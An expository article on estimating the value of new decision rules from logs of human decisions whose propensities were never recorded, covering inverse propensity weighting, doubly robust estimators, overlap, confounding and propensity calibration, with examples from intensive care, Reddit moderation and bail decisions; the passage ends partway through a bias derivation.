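# Learning from logs of human decisions whose probabilities were not recorded

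## What is missing from a log of human decisions?

Hospitals, online platforms, courts and AI companies keep large records of decisions that people made at work. Such a record, or *log*, lists what someone knew in each case, what they did and, sometimes, what happened next. Researchers use logs to estimate how well a different decision rule would have done on the same kind of cases, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. Searching the log for the best rule is called *policy learning*. Both let a hospital or a website judge a new rule before trying it on patients or users. Researchers developed most of the standard methods for software that made the logged decisions itself. These methods need the probability of each decision when it was made, which software can store but people cannot supply.

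### Three records

A patient in intensive care starts on norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, at 18:20, at a rate of 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight per minute. At 18:25 the nurse doubles the rate, and it stays there until 20:00. The example comes from MIMIC's *The inputevents table*, a documentation page for MIMIC-IV, a public database of patient records from a Boston hospital. The nurse's change closes one row of the table and opens another. The rows identify the patient and the caregiver who documented the infusion, and they give the drug, the rate, the times and the patient's weight. A status field is meant to indicate why an infusion ended, but the status for a case like this is "Changed", which doesn't give the reason for the change. The blood pressure that may have worried the nurse is in another table. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*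 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes further tables of vital signs, laboratory results and orders, along with dates of death up to one year after the last discharge. The infusion table has no column for the rates the nurse considered and rejected or for the probability of doubling the dose.

The second record comes from Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) describes a comment that a bot removed because of a filtered word, a human moderator approved, and a second human moderator removed again. Each step leaves an entry in the moderation log. An entry can hold the action, the time, the moderator's name, some details, and the comment's author and text, according to aPRAW's *Subreddit Moderation*, the manual of a programming library for reading Reddit. Alipour and colleagues collected 3.7 million comments, but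 only 594,000 came with a reason they could interpret.

Moderators also look at much more than the log entry contains. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 moderators about the queue where Reddit gathers flagged posts and comments. Most of them regularly leave the queue to read the surrounding conversation, the user's history or earlier moderation actions, and the log entry has no field for what they find. It also has no field for the consequences of the decision. Lacking a better measure, Alipour and colleagues treated the last action on each comment as the correct one.

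The third record is a volunteer's answer to the question "Why can't we divide by 0?" for OpenAssistant, a project that collected written conversations for training AI assistants. Its dataset stores the question, the text of each reply, an identifier for the writer, and the rank and quality ratings that other volunteers gave. This question has at least two replies, which explain the answer slightly differently. The numbers in the record all concern the finished text. Nobody recorded what else the writer might have written, or how likely the writer was to give this answer.

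### Terms

The same terms describe all three cases. The *context* $x$ is the information recorded before a decision. The *action* $a$ is what the person did, and the *reward* $r$ is a number that scores the outcome.

| Record | Context | Action | Reward | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infusion | Vital signs, laboratory results, earlier doses | Double the rate | Survival, for up to a year after discharge | Absent |
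| Comment | Text and author | Remove or approve | None; a later reversal can stand in for one | Absent |
| Reply | The question and any earlier messages | The text written | Ranks and ratings from other volunteers | Absent |

The *logging policy* is the way in which the people in the log made their decisions. Many papers call it the behaviour policy. The *propensity* $\mu(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the logging policy takes action $a$ in recorded context $x$. The *target policy* $\pi$ is the new rule under study, and it too can be random, with probability $\pi(a\mid x)$ for each action. What one wants to know is the target policy's value, its average reward over the contexts that arise:

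$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a]\Big].$$

### Why the average logged reward is the wrong number

Suppose 100 cases share one context. The human took action A in 80 of them, with a mean reward of 0.5, and action B in the other 20, with a mean reward of 0.7. The average reward in the log is 0.54. A target policy that picks A and B half the time each would have an average reward of $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.7=0.60$. The logged average is a good estimate of how well the human did, but it is too low for the target policy because the human chose A, the action with the lower mean reward, far more often than the target policy would.

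Real logs are harder to correct than a log with one context and two actions, because contexts differ and people choose actions to suit them. Patients on a high dose of norepinephrine are usually sicker than patients on a low dose, so a raw comparison of the two groups makes the high dose look harmful. Each record also shows the reward of only the action taken. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) points out that the log therefore has no reward for cases where the new policy would have chosen differently.

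### Three estimators

One remedy is to predict the rewards that nobody saw. An analyst fits a *reward model* $\hat r(x,a)$ to the log, then averages its predictions over the actions that the target policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{RM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

Papers often call this the direct method. It doesn't use the propensities, which makes it appealing for human logs. But the model learns mostly from actions the human favoured, so it may predict poorly where the target policy chooses other actions.

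*Inverse propensity weighting* leaves the rewards as they are and changes how much each one counts. Every record gets the weight $w_i=\pi(a_i\mid x_i)/\mu(a_i\mid x_i)$, and the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i r_i.$$

If the human took an action half as often as the target policy would, each record of that action counts double. This gives the right answer on average because the propensity cancels. The human takes action $a$ with probability $\mu(a\mid x)$, and the weight divides by $\mu(a\mid x)$, which leaves $\pi(a\mid x)$. In the example, each A record gets weight $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and each B record gets $0.5/0.2=2.5$. The estimate is $(80\times0.625\times0.5+20\times2.5\times0.7)/100=0.60$, which is the correct value.

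The price is noise, since a few heavily weighted records can dominate the sum. A common measure of the damage is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted log:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Here the effective sample size is $100^2/156.25=64$. Moving from the human's 80/20 split to an even one loses about a third of the data, and a target policy further from the human's habits would lose more. Wang's *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild* presents a proof that much of this noise is unavoidable. If contexts are rich enough and rewards may follow any pattern, no estimator can improve on the worst-case error of inverse propensity weighting by more than a constant factor.

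The self-normalised version divides by the sum of the weights in place of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The self-normalised estimate has a small bias, which fades as the log grows, but it is less noisy than the plain estimate. In the example the weights sum to 100, so both estimates are 0.60. Over repeated samples they would differ, because the human would not always choose B exactly 20 times in 100. If each reward is 0 or 1, the standard error is about 0.082 for the plain estimate and about 0.060 for the self-normalised one. The smaller error is close to what 64 records made by the target policy itself would give.

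Jeunen and Gupta (2026) prefer an estimator that subtracts a constant from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards. In *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, they proved that with the best constant, its error in large samples is never worse than that of self-normalisation. In this example the error falls only from 0.060 to 0.058, but the gain can be large when the two policies differ greatly.

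The *doubly robust estimator* combines the two approaches. It starts from the reward model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct the model's mistakes:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

A crude reward model that ignores the action and predicts 0.54 every time gives an estimate of 0.54 on its own. With the correct weights, the second term adds 0.06 and brings the estimate back to 0.60. Dudík and colleagues showed that the bias depends on the product of the error in the reward model and the error in the propensities, so the bias is zero if either error is zero.

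They also tested the three estimators on nine public classification datasets. For each example, they picked one action at random, with equal probabilities, and hid the outcomes of the others. The reward model had by far the largest bias, and the doubly robust estimator had a smaller overall error than inverse propensity weighting. But the researchers knew the exact propensities because they had set them.

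### What a wrong propensity does

Suppose an analyst of the 100 cases believes that the human takes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Each propensity is off by only ten percentage points, but the weights become 0.556 and 5, and the estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.92. This is impossible, since a policy that always chose B would earn only 0.7. Nearly all of the error comes from B, because the analyst halved its propensity and so doubled its weight. Self-normalisation lowers the estimate to 0.64. The doubly robust estimator gives 0.68 with the crude reward model and 0.60 with an accurate one.

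An analyst can check the assumed propensities by averaging the weights, which should average 1 if the propensities are correct. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024) uses this fact to explain self-normalisation. In this case the weights average 1.44, a sign that the propensities may be wrong. But some wrong propensities also give an average of 1. If the analyst assumes that the human chose between A and B by tossing a fair coin, every record gets a weight of exactly 1, and the estimate is 0.54, the human's own average.

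### What the estimators need

Correct propensities are one of three conditions. Inverse propensity weighting requires them, the doubly robust estimator requires them only if its reward model is wrong, and the reward model does not use them.

*Overlap* requires that every action the target policy may take had a positive propensity. If the human had chosen A all 100 times, there would be no B records to weight, and the sum would lack the 0.35 that B contributes to the target policy's value of 0.60. A reward model would still produce an estimate for B, but it would have to rely on other contexts or its own assumptions, and these 100 records could not be used to correct the estimate.

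The last condition is that there is no *unmeasured confounder*, meaning an unrecorded factor that affects both the human's action and the reward. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) calls this condition sequential ignorability and describes it as the canonical assumption of the field. Suppose the human chose B for the 20 patients who looked stronger, but nobody recorded how they looked. The propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 are still correct for the recorded context, but the mean reward of 0.7 is partly due to the patients' condition. All three estimators return 0.60, which may be wrong. Double robustness does not help, because both of its parts rely on the same incomplete context.

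The formulas above also treat each case as a single decision. In intensive care, each dose changes the patient's condition before the next, and the weights of successive decisions multiply. Five decisions with a weight of 2.5 each have a combined weight of almost 98. Because the weights multiply, modest errors in the propensities compound quickly.

### Why a recommender system can store its probabilities

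Engineers can meet two of the three conditions when they build a recommender system. The software computes a probability for each item it might show, draws one item according to those probabilities, and can save the probability alongside the click. Dudík and colleagues call this "perfect logging". *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies a streaming platform's home page, where the designer sets the propensities. Confounding cannot arise in that setting, because the system computes the probabilities from the recorded context and then uses only those probabilities to pick an item at random.

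The designer can choose propensities to make later evaluation more accurate. Douglas and colleagues simulated a platform with 10,000 items and a target policy that spread its choices over the ten best. They found that 1,000 records from a logging policy that favoured promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from one that picked items uniformly at random.

Some machine logs also lack recorded probabilities. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates an automated health coach built on a language model. The evaluation had to reconstruct the logging probabilities by fitting classifiers to the coach's past choices. The fitted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average for the choice of tool, and by 5 for the style of reply. Wang also lists missing probabilities as a practical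 obstacle for commercial systems, along with human operators who overrule the software for reasons that nobody records.

If software fails to log its probabilities, an engineer can fix the oversight before the next log begins. But a nurse who doubles an infusion does not compute a probability and then draw a random number, so there is no probability to record. Lee and Paik (2024), in *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy*, note that many current estimators assume full knowledge of the logging policy, and they give human decision data as a case where an analyst must estimate it.

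Human logs therefore raise three problems. First, the propensities are unknown, and in real data an analyst can seldom find them by counting, as was possible in the 80/20 example, because hardly any two patients or comments share a context. Second, if people always respond to a situation in the same way, the propensities of the other actions are zero. Third, even an accurate propensity can mislead if the person acted on something the log does not contain.

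## What does it mean for a human decision to have a probability?

The propensity of a human decision is a frequency, and it depends on what the log records. If doctors treated half of the patients who share a particular chart, the propensity of treatment for that chart is 0.5, even if each doctor was certain whether to treat each patient for reasons that are missing from the log.

Let $u$ stand for everything outside the log that helped to determine the action, such as who decided, how tired they were and what they noticed at the bedside. The propensity averages over all of it:

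$$\mu(a\mid x)=\sum_u p(u\mid x)\,\mu(a\mid x,u).$$

Here $\mu(a\mid x,u)$ is the probability of the action once $u$ is known. Even if it is 0 or 1 for every $u$, its average over $u$ can lie between the two. Adding a column to the log can change the propensity, because it moves information from $u$ into $x$.

The average mixes three kinds of variation. People differ from one another, so the action depends on who is on duty. One person can treat the same case differently on Monday and on Friday. People also respond to facts that nobody recorded. Inverse propensity weighting can often handle the first two kinds of variation, but the third may bias its estimates.

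### Two wards with the same log

Suppose 100 patients on a ward have identical charts. Fifty received a treatment, and 60% of them survived. The other 50 did not, and 80% of them survived. Both propensities are 0.5, so inverse propensity weighting estimates a survival rate of 60% for a policy of treating everyone and 80% for treating no one, which makes the treatment look harmful.

Two very different wards could have produced this log. On the two-doctor ward, one doctor always treats patients like these and the other never does, so treatment is random only because a random draw decides who is on duty. Because of this draw, the two doctors' patients are alike on average in every respect, recorded or not. If the doctors' care is otherwise the same, the treatment really is harmful.

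On the one-doctor ward, the doctor treats whenever a patient looks worse than the chart suggests, which happens half the time. Treatment helped these patients, only 40% of whom would have survived without it. It would also have raised survival among the others from 80% to 90%.

| Policy | Estimate from the log | True value, two-doctor ward | True value, one-doctor ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
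| Treat no one | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

On the one-doctor ward, the estimates rank the policies in the wrong order, even though the propensity of 0.5 is exactly right for the recorded context. The two wards' logs are identical, so no statistical test on them can distinguish the wards.

The error has a simple form. Let $m_a(x,u)$ be the mean reward of action $a$ for patients with chart $x$ and unrecorded circumstances $u$. For a policy that always takes action $a$, the bias of inverse propensity weighting in context $x$ is

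$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_u\big(\mu(a\mid x,u),\,m_a(x,u)\big)}{\mu(a\mid x)}.$$

On the one-doctor ward, the covariance for treatment is −0.075. Dividing by 0.5 gives a bias of −0.15, so the estimate is 0.60 instead of the true 0.75. On the two-doctor ward, $u$ is the doctor's name, which affects survival only through the treatment, so the covariance is zero.

Differences between people can also produce a covariance. A ward manager might send the sickest patients to the doctor who always treats, or that doctor might also be better at everything else. Inconsistency in a single doctor produces a covariance if the doctor is tired at night and skips the treatment, and patients admitted at night are sicker. But a reaction to an unrecorded fact doesn't produce one if the fact has no bearing on the outcome.

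### When fixed habits add up to a random policy

Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, proved a general version of the two-doctor argument. They studied online advertising logs that recorded the advertisements shown and the clicks on them, but no probabilities. The system that chose the advertisements might have had no randomness. Their key observation was that a system that always shows advertisement A on one day and B on the next can count as one that picks each with probability 0.5, provided that both days have the same number of visitors, drawn from the same population.

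For $T$ decisions, let $\mu_t$ be the policy in force at decision $t$. The equivalent random policy is the average

$$\bar\mu(a\mid x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mu_t(a\mid x).$$

The theorem concerns a version of inverse propensity weighting that divides by $\max\{\hat\mu(a\mid x),\tau\}$, where $\hat\mu$ is an estimate of the propensity and $\tau$ is a floor that prevents enormous weights. The expected result is the same whether the sequence of policies made the decisions or $\bar\mu$ made all of them. This is true for any $\hat\mu$, so the theorem allows an analyst to treat the sequence as one random policy but doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Because of the floor, the estimate is on average at or below the true value even with perfect propensities, and it can be far below if the target policy often chooses actions that were rare in the log.

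The proof is mostly a rearrangement of sums. The expected contribution of decision $t$ depends on $\mu_t$ and the distribution of cases. If that distribution never changes, the policies affect the expected total only through their average. The randomness comes from which cases happen to arrive instead of from a random number generator.

The argument assumes that cases arrive independently from one fixed distribution, that the policies do not depend on the data used for evaluation, and that each policy chooses using only the recorded context. An advertising system can be designed to meet the last condition, but the doctor on the one-doctor ward violates it.

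Human teams can break the other conditions in ordinary ways. If a hospital stops using a drug in November, its untreated patients are winter patients, who may be sicker. Adding the date to the context does not help, because only one policy was in force on any given date. Annotators' habits may also drift. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, for tweets whose labels all came within a minute, and a score 0.33 lower for tweets whose labels came more than a day apart. Later batches had much longer gaps between labels, so drift is not the only possible cause. But if habits do drift and later batches also contain different kinds of tweets, the averaging argument fails.

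People also learn from results. Suppose a treatment works for half of all patients. A doctor gives it to one patient, and gives it to the next only if it worked. Half the time it works, and the doctor's log then holds two treated patients with an expected success rate of 75%. Otherwise the log holds one treated patient and a success rate of 0%. An analyst who evaluated many such logs separately, estimating each propensity by counting, would get an average success rate of 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%.

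### The cost of a fuller record

In the one-doctor ward, recording how ill each patient looks would make the unmeasured confounder part of the context, but it would also eliminate overlap. The new field would predict the treatment perfectly, so the propensities would change from 0.5 to 0 and 1.

Recording more variables makes it more plausible that no confounder is missing, but it also makes the action easier to predict. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) studied this tension in general in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Their analysis uses *strict overlap*, which for two actions means that every propensity lies between some positive number $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. Many modern estimators need this stronger condition for their accuracy guarantees.

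Strict overlap limits how predictable people can be. The best possible classifier guesses the most likely action in each context and is right with probability at most $1-\eta$, so no classifier can have an overall accuracy above $1-\eta$. If a model can predict 95% of a doctor's decisions on new cases, there must be contexts in which one action has a propensity of 0.05 or less. If a target policy always takes the rare action in those contexts, each record of that action there gets a weight of at least 20.

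The limit becomes harder to satisfy as the record includes more variables. D'Amour and colleagues bounded the Kullback–Leibler divergence between treated and untreated cases, which measures how easily one can tell the two distributions apart. With groups of equal size and $\eta=0.1$, the bound is about 1.76, whether the log has ten variables or a thousand. Each new variable adds to the divergence or leaves it unchanged, so in a very long record the average variable can add almost nothing. This is hard to believe of intensive care, where clinicians read many of the variables to choose a treatment. Overlap can still hold in a long record if the decision depends on only a few variables, or on a summary of them, and that summary has overlap.

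### How predictable are people?

Magistrates in Harris County, Texas, are fairly predictable. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,361 bail cases before 21 magistrates. In each case, the magistrate decided whether to grant a personal bond, which lets a defendant leave without paying up front. For each magistrate, the researchers found every small decision tree (a short sequence of yes-or-no questions about age, charges and so on) that fitted the decisions almost as well as the best one.

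In about 18% of cases, all of the judge's trees predicted wrongly. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these cases and found an explanation each time: an error on a form, information from outside the county, or details from the hearing, such as how violent an assault was. Charges outside the county and the violence of an assault may also predict what a defendant does after release, so some of the apparent randomness in this log is probably confounding.

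After removing those cases, the researchers could match at least 85% of the decisions of 17 judges with a tree at most five questions deep. But removing them inflates the match rate, because it discards cases that the trees got wrong. On the full set of cases, the accuracy of the best tree for each judge ranged from about 60% to 99%, with a median of 78%. If the 99% accuracy held on new cases, that judge would have almost no overlap in some contexts.

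The judges were much more consistent with themselves than with each other. Two similar cases got the same decision 76% of the time from one judge, but only about 55% of the time from two different judges. Because the cases weren't identical, some of the remaining 24% for a single judge may reflect differences between the cases rather than inconsistency. For one pair of judges, the fitted trees predicted different decisions for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger, which is close to the example of the two-doctor ward. But cases were probably not assigned quite at random. A classifier could identify the judge from the case details with 12.7% accuracy, compared with 4.8% by chance.

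Doctors treating sepsis seem harder to predict. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained models on hourly records of 33,779 patients. Predicted doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs correlated only weakly with the real ones. This weak correlation is encouraging for overlap, but the variation could have come from habit, inconsistency or something at the bedside. Knowing the real doses barely improved predictions of how ill patients would be 6 to 18 hours later. The differences in dose may have had little effect, or the models may have failed to detect it.

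### Asking the same person twice

To isolate inconsistency, researchers have to give the same person the same case twice, and ordinary logs almost never contain such repeats. Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues (2026), in *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, had pathologists on a training course score 15 tumour samples and then score them again the next day under different labels. These scores help determine who receives an immunotherapy drug. The pathologists repeated their verdict 95.9% of the time at one treatment threshold and 91.4% at the other. Training probably made them more consistent than usual, although the course deliberately included many samples near the thresholds, which probably had the opposite effect.

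People can agree with their own earlier decisions much less often when cases are unclear or more time has passed. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a comparison in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies after six months. They agreed with themselves on 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of benign samples with abnormal cells.

Treatment choices also vary more between doctors than for the same doctor. In *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, obstetricians read descriptions of real emergencies and chose a treatment. Their choices matched the documented treatment in 49 of 60 cases they had handled themselves (82%), but in only 29 of 60 cases a colleague had handled (48%), though some may have remembered their own cases.

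Paid annotators are less consistent than the pathologists on the training course. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked 16 people to label the same 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. The researchers had picked these texts because earlier annotators disagreed about them. On average, people agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time and with each other 66.7% of the time. Preferences between AI responses may be no more consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them.

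Such inconsistency can lean in particular directions, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in two datasets of the kind used to train AI models on human ratings (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Even an exact rate of self-agreement does not determine the propensities. When Abercrombie and colleagues asked whether texts were offensive, annotators repeated their answer 74.4% of the time. This could happen if an annotator gave the usual answer to every text with probability 0.85, independently each time, since $0.85^2+0.15^2\approx0.745$. Every text would then have overlap. But the rate would be the same if the annotator always gave the same answer to 49% of the texts and gave either answer with equal probability on the rest, and overlap would then fail for the 49%.

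## How are the missing probabilities estimated, and how accurate must they be?

Two patients' charts are almost never identical, so an analyst can't estimate the probabilities by counting how often doctors chose each action for the same chart. The analyst instead fits a model that pools similar cases and uses the recorded context to predict a probability for every action the doctor could have taken. Any method that predicts categories can do this, but the analyst then divides by the predicted probability to compute a weight, so some errors matter far more than others.

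### Fitting a model of the decision-maker

The analyst first chooses the context, which should contain whatever the person knew that could also affect the reward, and nothing that happened after the decision. A blood test that came back an hour after a dose may predict the dose very well, because the dose changed the result, but the nurse could not have reacted to it. Variables that affect only the action, such as the name of the doctor on duty in the two-doctor ward, are usually better left out, because including them removes no bias and reduces overlap by making the action more predictable.

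Earlier decisions usually belong in the context too. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis, for example, mostly stay on the drug they already take. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, described each patient by the current measurements, the last treatment, the last outcome and a few summaries of earlier history. They then split the prediction in two. One decision tree estimated the probability $s(x)$ that the patient switches drugs, and another estimated the probability $q(a\mid x)$ of each new drug if there is a switch:

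$$\hat\mu(a\mid x)=\begin{cases}1-s(x) & \text{if } a \text{ is the current drug,}\\ s(x)\,q(a\mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Fitting usually means choosing the parameters that maximise $\sum_i\log\hat\mu(a_i\mid x_i)$, the log-likelihood of the recorded actions. A flexible model can raise this sum by partly memorising the log, which makes the estimated probabilities of the recorded actions too high and the weights too low. To prevent this, an analyst can use *cross-fitting*. The analyst splits the log into, say, five parts, fits the model on four and predicts the fifth, then rotates until every record has a prediction from a model fitted without it. All the records of one patient should go into the same part, because otherwise the model may base a prediction on what it memorised from that patient's other records.

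### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose doctors give a drug to 5% of patients with a certain kind of chart, and the target policy would give it to all of them. Each treated patient should have a weight of $1/0.05=20$. If the model estimates the propensity as 0.02, the weight becomes 50. In a log of 1,000 such patients, where the 50 who were treated have a mean reward of 0.6, this error raises the inverse propensity estimate from the correct 0.6 to 1.5.

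This mistake barely changes ordinary measures of prediction accuracy. With either propensity, the most likely action is "no drug", and that guess is right 95% of the time. The mean squared error of the predicted probabilities rises from 0.0475 to 0.0484, or about 2%. Estimating a propensity of 0.50 as 0.47 is an equally large error in percentage points, but it only moves the weight from 2 to 2.13. The relative error is therefore what matters, especially for rare actions that the target policy favours.

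Self-normalisation removes an error common to every weight. But if the model makes this mistake for only half the patients and is right about the other half, self-normalisation gives the first half 71% of the total weight instead of 50%.

### Checking and correcting calibration

A model is *calibrated* if people took an action about 5% of the time in the cases where the model gave it a probability of 0.05, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, an analyst groups held-out records by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each group with the share of its records in which people took the action.

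The check needs a lot of data for rare actions. Among 400 records with a true propensity of 0.05, the expected number with the action is 20, but chance could easily produce anything from 12 to 28. The observed share would then be between 0.03 and 0.07, which corresponds to weights between about 14 and 33.

If the model is miscalibrated, the analyst can keep its ranking of the cases and change the probabilities. *Platt scaling* passes the model's output through a fitted S-shaped curve. *Isotonic regression* is more flexible, and fits the best step function that never decreases as the model's output rises. The new probability on each step is the share of its records in which the action was taken. *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration* (2024) gives the weight for a policy that always takes the action, which is the number of records on the step divided by the number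 in which the action was taken. If 400 patients' records have fitted probabilities near 0.02 and form one step, and 20 of those patients received the drug, the weight is $400/20=20$ instead of about 50.

Recalibration can fix only part of the error. Klaassen, Rabenseifner and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation*, divide the mean squared error of a fitted propensity into two terms:

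$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\mu-\mu)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mu\mid\hat\mu)\big]}_{\text{lack of precision}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[\mu\mid\hat\mu]-\hat\mu)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}}.$$

Suppose doctors treat 10% of mild cases and 90% of severe ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A model that returns 0.5 for everyone has no calibration error, because doctors do treat half of all patients. But its mean squared error is 0.16, all from the first term, and its weights would not correct for severity. An analyst therefore needs a model that is well calibrated and also predicts well.

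Recalibration also uses up data. Klaassen and colleagues review earlier work in which setting aside separate records for calibration gave unstable estimates in small samples. In their own simulations, reusing the cross-fitted predictions from the full sample worked better. They also found that, with a suitable split, recalibration did no harm even when the original propensities were already good.

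### Inspecting and limiting the weights

The earlier check that the weights average 1 has a stricter version, which takes each action separately. If the propensities are right, then for every action $a$

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=a\}}{\hat\mu(a\mid x_i)}\approx 1.$$

The analyst's assumption that the human tossed a fair coin between A and B passed the simple check, but it fails this one, which gives averages of 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B instead of about 1. The average should also be close to 1 within any large group of similar contexts, such as patients over 70 or comments with a link, so checking each group can show where a model goes wrong.

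A few very large weights may remain even if the model passes its checks. Analysts usually cap the weights or put a floor under the propensities. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) used a floor of 0.0001 on the propensities of clinicians' doses, which still allows a weight of about 10,000 for a single decision. A tighter limit reduces noise but adds bias, as the floor used by Strehl and colleagues does. Some analysts drop records with extreme propensities. Klaassen and colleagues warn that this also reduces noise but adds bias, and that losing even a few records can change the result in a small sample.

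Inspecting the weights does not reveal every problem. If the target policy calls for an action that people practically never took, the log will contain no record of it, and so no suspicious weight (Matsson and Johansson, 2021, *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*).

### Which kind of model?

Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues gave an early warning about calibration in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018). They began with a toy task where they knew the true propensities. At each of 15 steps, an agent moves in one of four directions on a flat map or stays put, with a reward near one corner and a penalty near another. The researchers estimated the propensities with *nearest neighbours*, which finds the most similar recorded cases and counts their actions, and varied the accuracy by changing the number of neighbours and the amount of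 data. A mean propensity error of only 0.06 could move the estimated value more than 50% away from the estimate made with the true propensities.

They then tested the models on intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, in which two treatments had 25 possible combinations of doses. For 500 patient states, they measured the distance between each model's probabilities and a reference distribution, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Nearest neighbours came closest to the reference at every level of severity. The neural network was often overconfident, and it was the worst of the four models for the sickest patients, who were also the rarest.

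This comparison probably favoured the nearest-neighbour model. Nobody knows the clinicians' true propensities, so Raghu and colleagues used the actions taken in similar states in the held-out data as the reference distribution, which is itself a nearest-neighbour estimate.

Three years later, Matsson and Johansson compared models on the same kind of records, but used accuracy and a binned calibration error instead, neither of which needs a reference distribution. They did not include nearest neighbours, but they did include *prototype models*, which compare each patient with a small set of real past patients that a doctor can look up and judge. Their prototype model stored ten such patients and used the two most similar for each prediction.

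| Model | Accuracy (2021) | Calibration error (2021) | Distance from reference, mildest and sickest patients (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.38 | 0.0112 | 0.249, 0.356 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.62 | 0.0037 | 0.214, 0.337 |
| Neural network, current state | 0.61 | 0.0041 | 0.213, 0.426 |
| Neural network, full history | 0.62 | 0.0056 | Not tested |
| Prototypes, current state | 0.56 | 0.0069 | Not tested |
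| Prototypes, full history | 0.57 | 0.0057 | Not tested |
| Nearest neighbours | Not tested | Not tested | 0.129, 0.199 |

In the 2021 comparison, neural networks were far better calibrated than logistic regression, the traditional choice. The random forest was as accurate as the neural network that was given the full history, and had a third less calibration error. The prototype model was about five percentage points less accurate, but a doctor can inspect it. The calibration errors look small partly because they are averaged over 25 actions, most of them rare. An error of 0.004 is harmless when the propensity is 0.5, but could change the weight by 40% or more when the propensity is 0.01.

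Simple models can also do well if they match the way people decide. Matsson and colleagues added a tree for the first prescription to their two-tree model for arthritis. The resulting model had a calibration error of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a single tree and 2.4 for a neural network that read the full history, and it ranked the likely treatments better. In sepsis, where doses change continually, splitting the decision among several trees did not help, and the neural network predicted slightly better than the trees.

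Later work has therefore weakened the case for nearest neighbours over neural networks, but it supports the concern about calibration. Much of the weakness of flexible models can also be corrected. In research that Klaassen and colleagues review, recalibration helped boosted trees considerably and logistic regression hardly at all. The 2026 sepsis study fits candidate models of the clinicians' policy on one part of the data, selects among them on another, and uses the resulting propensities in a doubly robust estimator.

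### How the two errors combine

The doubly robust estimator tolerates some error in the propensities, and a short calculation shows how much. Let $m(x,a)$ be the true mean reward of action $a$ in context $x$, and suppose that the analyst fitted $\hat\mu$ and $\hat r$ on other data, so that both are fixed functions here. In context $x$, the estimator's expected value is

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\hat r(x,a)+\sum_a\mu(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\hat\mu(a\mid x)}\big(m(x,a)-\hat r(x,a)\big).$$

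The factor $\mu(a\mid x)$ appears because that is how often the human takes each action. Subtracting the true value, $\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,m(x,a)$, and averaging over contexts leaves the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\Big(\frac{\mu(a\mid x)}{\hat\mu(a\mid x)}-1\Big)\big(m(x,a)-\hat r(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

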